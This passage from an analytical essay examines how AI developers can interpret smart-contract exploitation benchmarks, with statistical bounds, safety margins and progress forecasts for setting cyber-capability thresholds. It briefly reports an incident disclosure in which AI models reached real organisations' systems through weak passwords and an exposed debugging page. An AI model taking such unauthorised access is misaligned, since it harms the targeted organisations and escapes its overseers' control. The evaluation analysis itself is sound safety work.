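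The second premise is often false. Peng and colleagues' agents made no profit from simple flaws that nearly all of them could identify. Most of Anthropic's models failed on the textbook overflow in Truebit's contract, probably because the contract had no published source code. Agents also refuse tasks, run out of time or stop too early. A developer has to read the transcripts and fix any of these problems before a low score can count as evidence of inability.

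In ExploitBench, the third premise is true by design, because each level builds on the one before. In smart-contract benchmarks, the shallow and deep cases are different bugs, and an agent may know what it needs for a hard case but not for an easy one. MiniMax-M2.7 scored low on CyberChainBench's easy exploitation cases and only slightly lower on the hard ones, where its score is equivalent to full profit on two or three cases. Kimi-K2.6 fits the argument better, because it did even worse on the easy cases and made no profit on the hard ones.

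Near-total failure on a well-checked test of shallow bugs is still reasonable evidence that an agent has little ability to find deep logic flaws. But the strongest models do not fail this badly, so this reasoning mainly applies to models that few people were worried about. Wrongly concluding that a model lacks this ability is also more dangerous than wrongly concluding that it has it, because the developer would release a capable model without adequate safeguards.

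### Treating shallow success as a warning

The opposite argument is precautionary:

1. The agent passes the shallow cases.
2. Some agents that pass them can also exploit deep flaws, and the shallow score does not show which.
3. Leaving a capable model without safeguards costs much more than adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary.
4. The developer should therefore treat the agent as capable of deep attacks until it has better evidence.

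This argument does not need a close relationship between shallow and deep scores. Let p be the probability that an agent that passes has deep ability, H the cost of wrongly leaving it without safeguards, and C the cost of unnecessary safeguards. The expected cost of doing nothing is p × H, and the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C. Acting is the better choice when

p > C / (C + H)

If the first mistake is nine times as harmful as the second, a probability above 10% is enough. Nobody has good estimates of either harm, but the formula shows why a developer can reasonably act on weak evidence when the safeguards impose little burden.

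Whether the evidence supports the second premise depends on what "capable" means. On CyberChainBench, eight of the nine agents that scored above 10 on easy exploitation cases also took some money in hard cases. If one success counts as deep ability, the warning was nearly always right, at least when agents had hints about the flaw. But only two of those nine scored above 30 on hard cases, so the warning would usually have been wrong if it were taken to predict reliable success.

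Two of the tests in the Opus 5 system card show how much a score for early progress can miss:

| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any progress | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, attempts with any progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147, attempts with a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |

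Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were nearly equal at starting, but Mythos 5 was much better at finishing. The OSS-Fuzz exploit counts are small enough for luck to matter, but the Firefox results come from 250 attempts per model. Like the ExploitBench results, both sets of results are only an analogy for smart contracts.

When every strong model passes a shallow test, the developer is in effect treating all its new models as capable, which can be sensible. OpenAI was already planning in December 2025 as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

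The policy is harder to defend at Critical, where safeguards interfere with development itself. Safeguards also affect people who protect software. Anthropic blocks Opus 5 from looking for flaws in compiled programs because attackers do this more often than defenders, but it accepts that the block also stops some harmless work. It allows the model to look for flaws in source code and offers exemptions to verified security professionals.

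### What 0 of 22 and 12 of 12 can show

Testing deep flaws directly avoids relying on either argument, but there are few suitable cases. If an agent has a true success rate q, its chance of failing all n cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The upper bound for Peng and colleagues' 22 incidents is 1 − 0.05^(1/22) ≈ 0.13. The matching lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview's 12 successes in 12 cases is 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78.

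Both bounds assume that the cases are a random sample of the flaws the developer cares about, and that success on one case is independent of success on another. Neither is quite right, because both sets consist of publicly reported thefts, and results are likely to be correlated across cases that share a type of flaw.

The two rates also measure different things. Mythos Preview had eight attempts at each contract, so the 78% is its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. The 13% is the chance that at least one of five agents succeeds when each tries once. If we treat those agents as one agent making five independent attempts, its success rate per attempt is at most

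1 − (1 − 0.127)^(1/5) ≈ 0.027

If the true success rate per attempt is at most 2.7%, the rate over eight attempts is at most 1 − (1 − 0.027)⁸ ≈ 20%. In the other test, the true rate over eight attempts is at least 78%. Small samples alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

The formula for the upper bound also gives the number of cases a developer needs. If the agent fails every case, 29 cases rule out a success rate above 10%, 59 rule out a rate above 5%, and 299 rule out a rate above 1%. Even low rates can matter, because a thief who can attack 60 similar contracts would expect three successes at a rate of 5%.

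An agent that failed all of CyberChainBench's recent hard cases (probably about nine) could still have a true success rate of 28%. One lucky success also makes a big difference in a small test. With 22 cases, it would raise the upper bound on that rate from 13% to 20%.

Partial credit would provide more information from each case. ExploitBench gives partial credit through 16 milestones. A smart-contract test could similarly record whether the agent identified the flaw, distorted the price and ended with a profit.

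### Shallow scores with a safety margin

A developer could set its warning threshold well below the score on shallow tests that it associates with dangerous ability. Shallow tests need few enough resources to run often. METR's template suggests light tests each time the effective computing power used in training doubles, and Google may use automated benchmarks to confirm that an updated model remains below its critical level.

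The margin is hard to choose because five agents with easy scores of about 40 on CyberChainBench had hard scores between 13 and 33, so there is no clear level at which to raise the alarm. Models also quickly approach the maximum score on shallow tests. Axios reports that OpenAI's models went from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden text. At that pace, a model would reach 100% about six weeks later.

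Epoch AI notes that many early comparisons of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview used benchmarks where scores were already near the maximum, which made it hard to see how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits. Cheng and colleagues write that when Anthropic first tested Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was difficult enough to measure its abilities. A safety margin on medium-difficulty cases would probably work better, because the leading models still score differently on them.

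### Direct tests on recent deep cases

Recent deep cases come closest to the ability that OpenAI's Critical level describes, but newer models may soon have seen them in training. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues published their results on 12 thefts from that year. Opus 5, released two months later, has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, so its training data may include accounts of all 12.

Developers could write new contracts with deep flaws and keep them private, as Irregular does with its network scenarios. They could also choose how many cases to build. But the contracts would contain only flaws the designers could think of, and developers most need to know about the flaws nobody has thought of.

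Past thefts also include only contracts that somebody managed to rob. OpenAI notes that many widely used contracts receive much more scrutiny than those in EVMbench and may be harder to exploit. A high score on past thefts is therefore weak evidence that an agent would succeed against hardened contracts. A better test would have agents search for unknown flaws in contracts that have survived years of use, much as OSS-Fuzz does with updated software. Failure to find a flaw would be hard to interpret, though, because some of those contracts may have no serious flaw.

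### Money extracted and attacks at scale

A threshold based on how much money an agent steals in simulation would measure harm more directly, which suits Google's definition, and would reflect how thoroughly the agent exploits a flaw. But a few rich contracts dominate the totals, and their flaws aren't necessarily deep, so a model could cross a dollar threshold by exploiting Truebit alone. Real thieves may also take less than a simulation suggests, because withdrawal limits like Hydration's can block part of a theft.

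Measuring success in money does capture a danger that tests of deep ability miss, because cheap, shallow attacks can do serious harm if repeated often enough. Access control failures alone account for almost $1 billion of the losses in Beyer's collection. *It was in the system card*, a post on a personal blog, describes Anthropic's July disclosure of three incidents in which its models reached real organisations' systems. The methods included weak passwords and an exposed debugging page, and Anthropic said that Claude had not found or exploited any complex vulnerabilities.

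The harm from automated theft depends on which contracts the attacker can scan. In the 2025 sweep of token contracts, GPT-5 found about $1.30 per contract at a cost of $1.22. A million similar contracts would yield about $1.3 million before costs, which is far from catastrophic. If costs fell by 90%, profit would rise about 15-fold even if the agent got no better, and many more people might find such theft worthwhile. The amount available to steal would stay the same, but it could be much larger if attackers also scanned older contracts that hold more money.

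Defenders can run the same cheap scans, and they are most likely to find shallow flaws first. This helps projects that haven't launched yet more than contracts already on a blockchain, whose developers usually can't change the code. A threshold for shallow attacks at scale therefore makes sense alongside one for deep logic flaws. Shallow tests suit that threshold well because they measure the relevant ability directly.

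### Expected progress before the next test

Even a good test only describes the models that exist when the developer runs it. A developer can allow for this by acting when it expects a model to cross the threshold before the next full assessment. If a score rises by g points a month and the next assessment is T months away, the alarm should sound at

alarm level = threshold − g × T

On CyberChainBench's hard exploitation cases, scores rose from 0 with GPT-5.2 to 30.7 with GPT-5.4, a rate of at least 6 points a month. METR's template calls for a full assessment at least every six months in most circumstances. At that rate, the score could rise about 37 points between assessments, so the warning level needs to be about 37 points below the threshold. For any threshold below 37, the warning should therefore have come while the hard score was still zero.

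The next model in the series, GPT-5.5, improved by only 2.5 points, so the same calculation could just as easily have produced a false alarm. Forecasts can also be too low. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of Epoch AI's trend.

Some frameworks already account for expected progress. Google can test more often or lower its alert thresholds if models improve faster than it expected. Anthropic's threshold for automated research can apply when the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, but its scaling policy has no equivalent rule for cyber.

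Forecasts leave a developer more room for judgement than test scores do, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to forecast slow progress. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter article, criticises Google's framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Developers could reduce this problem by publishing each forecast before the next test, so outsiders can compare it with the result.
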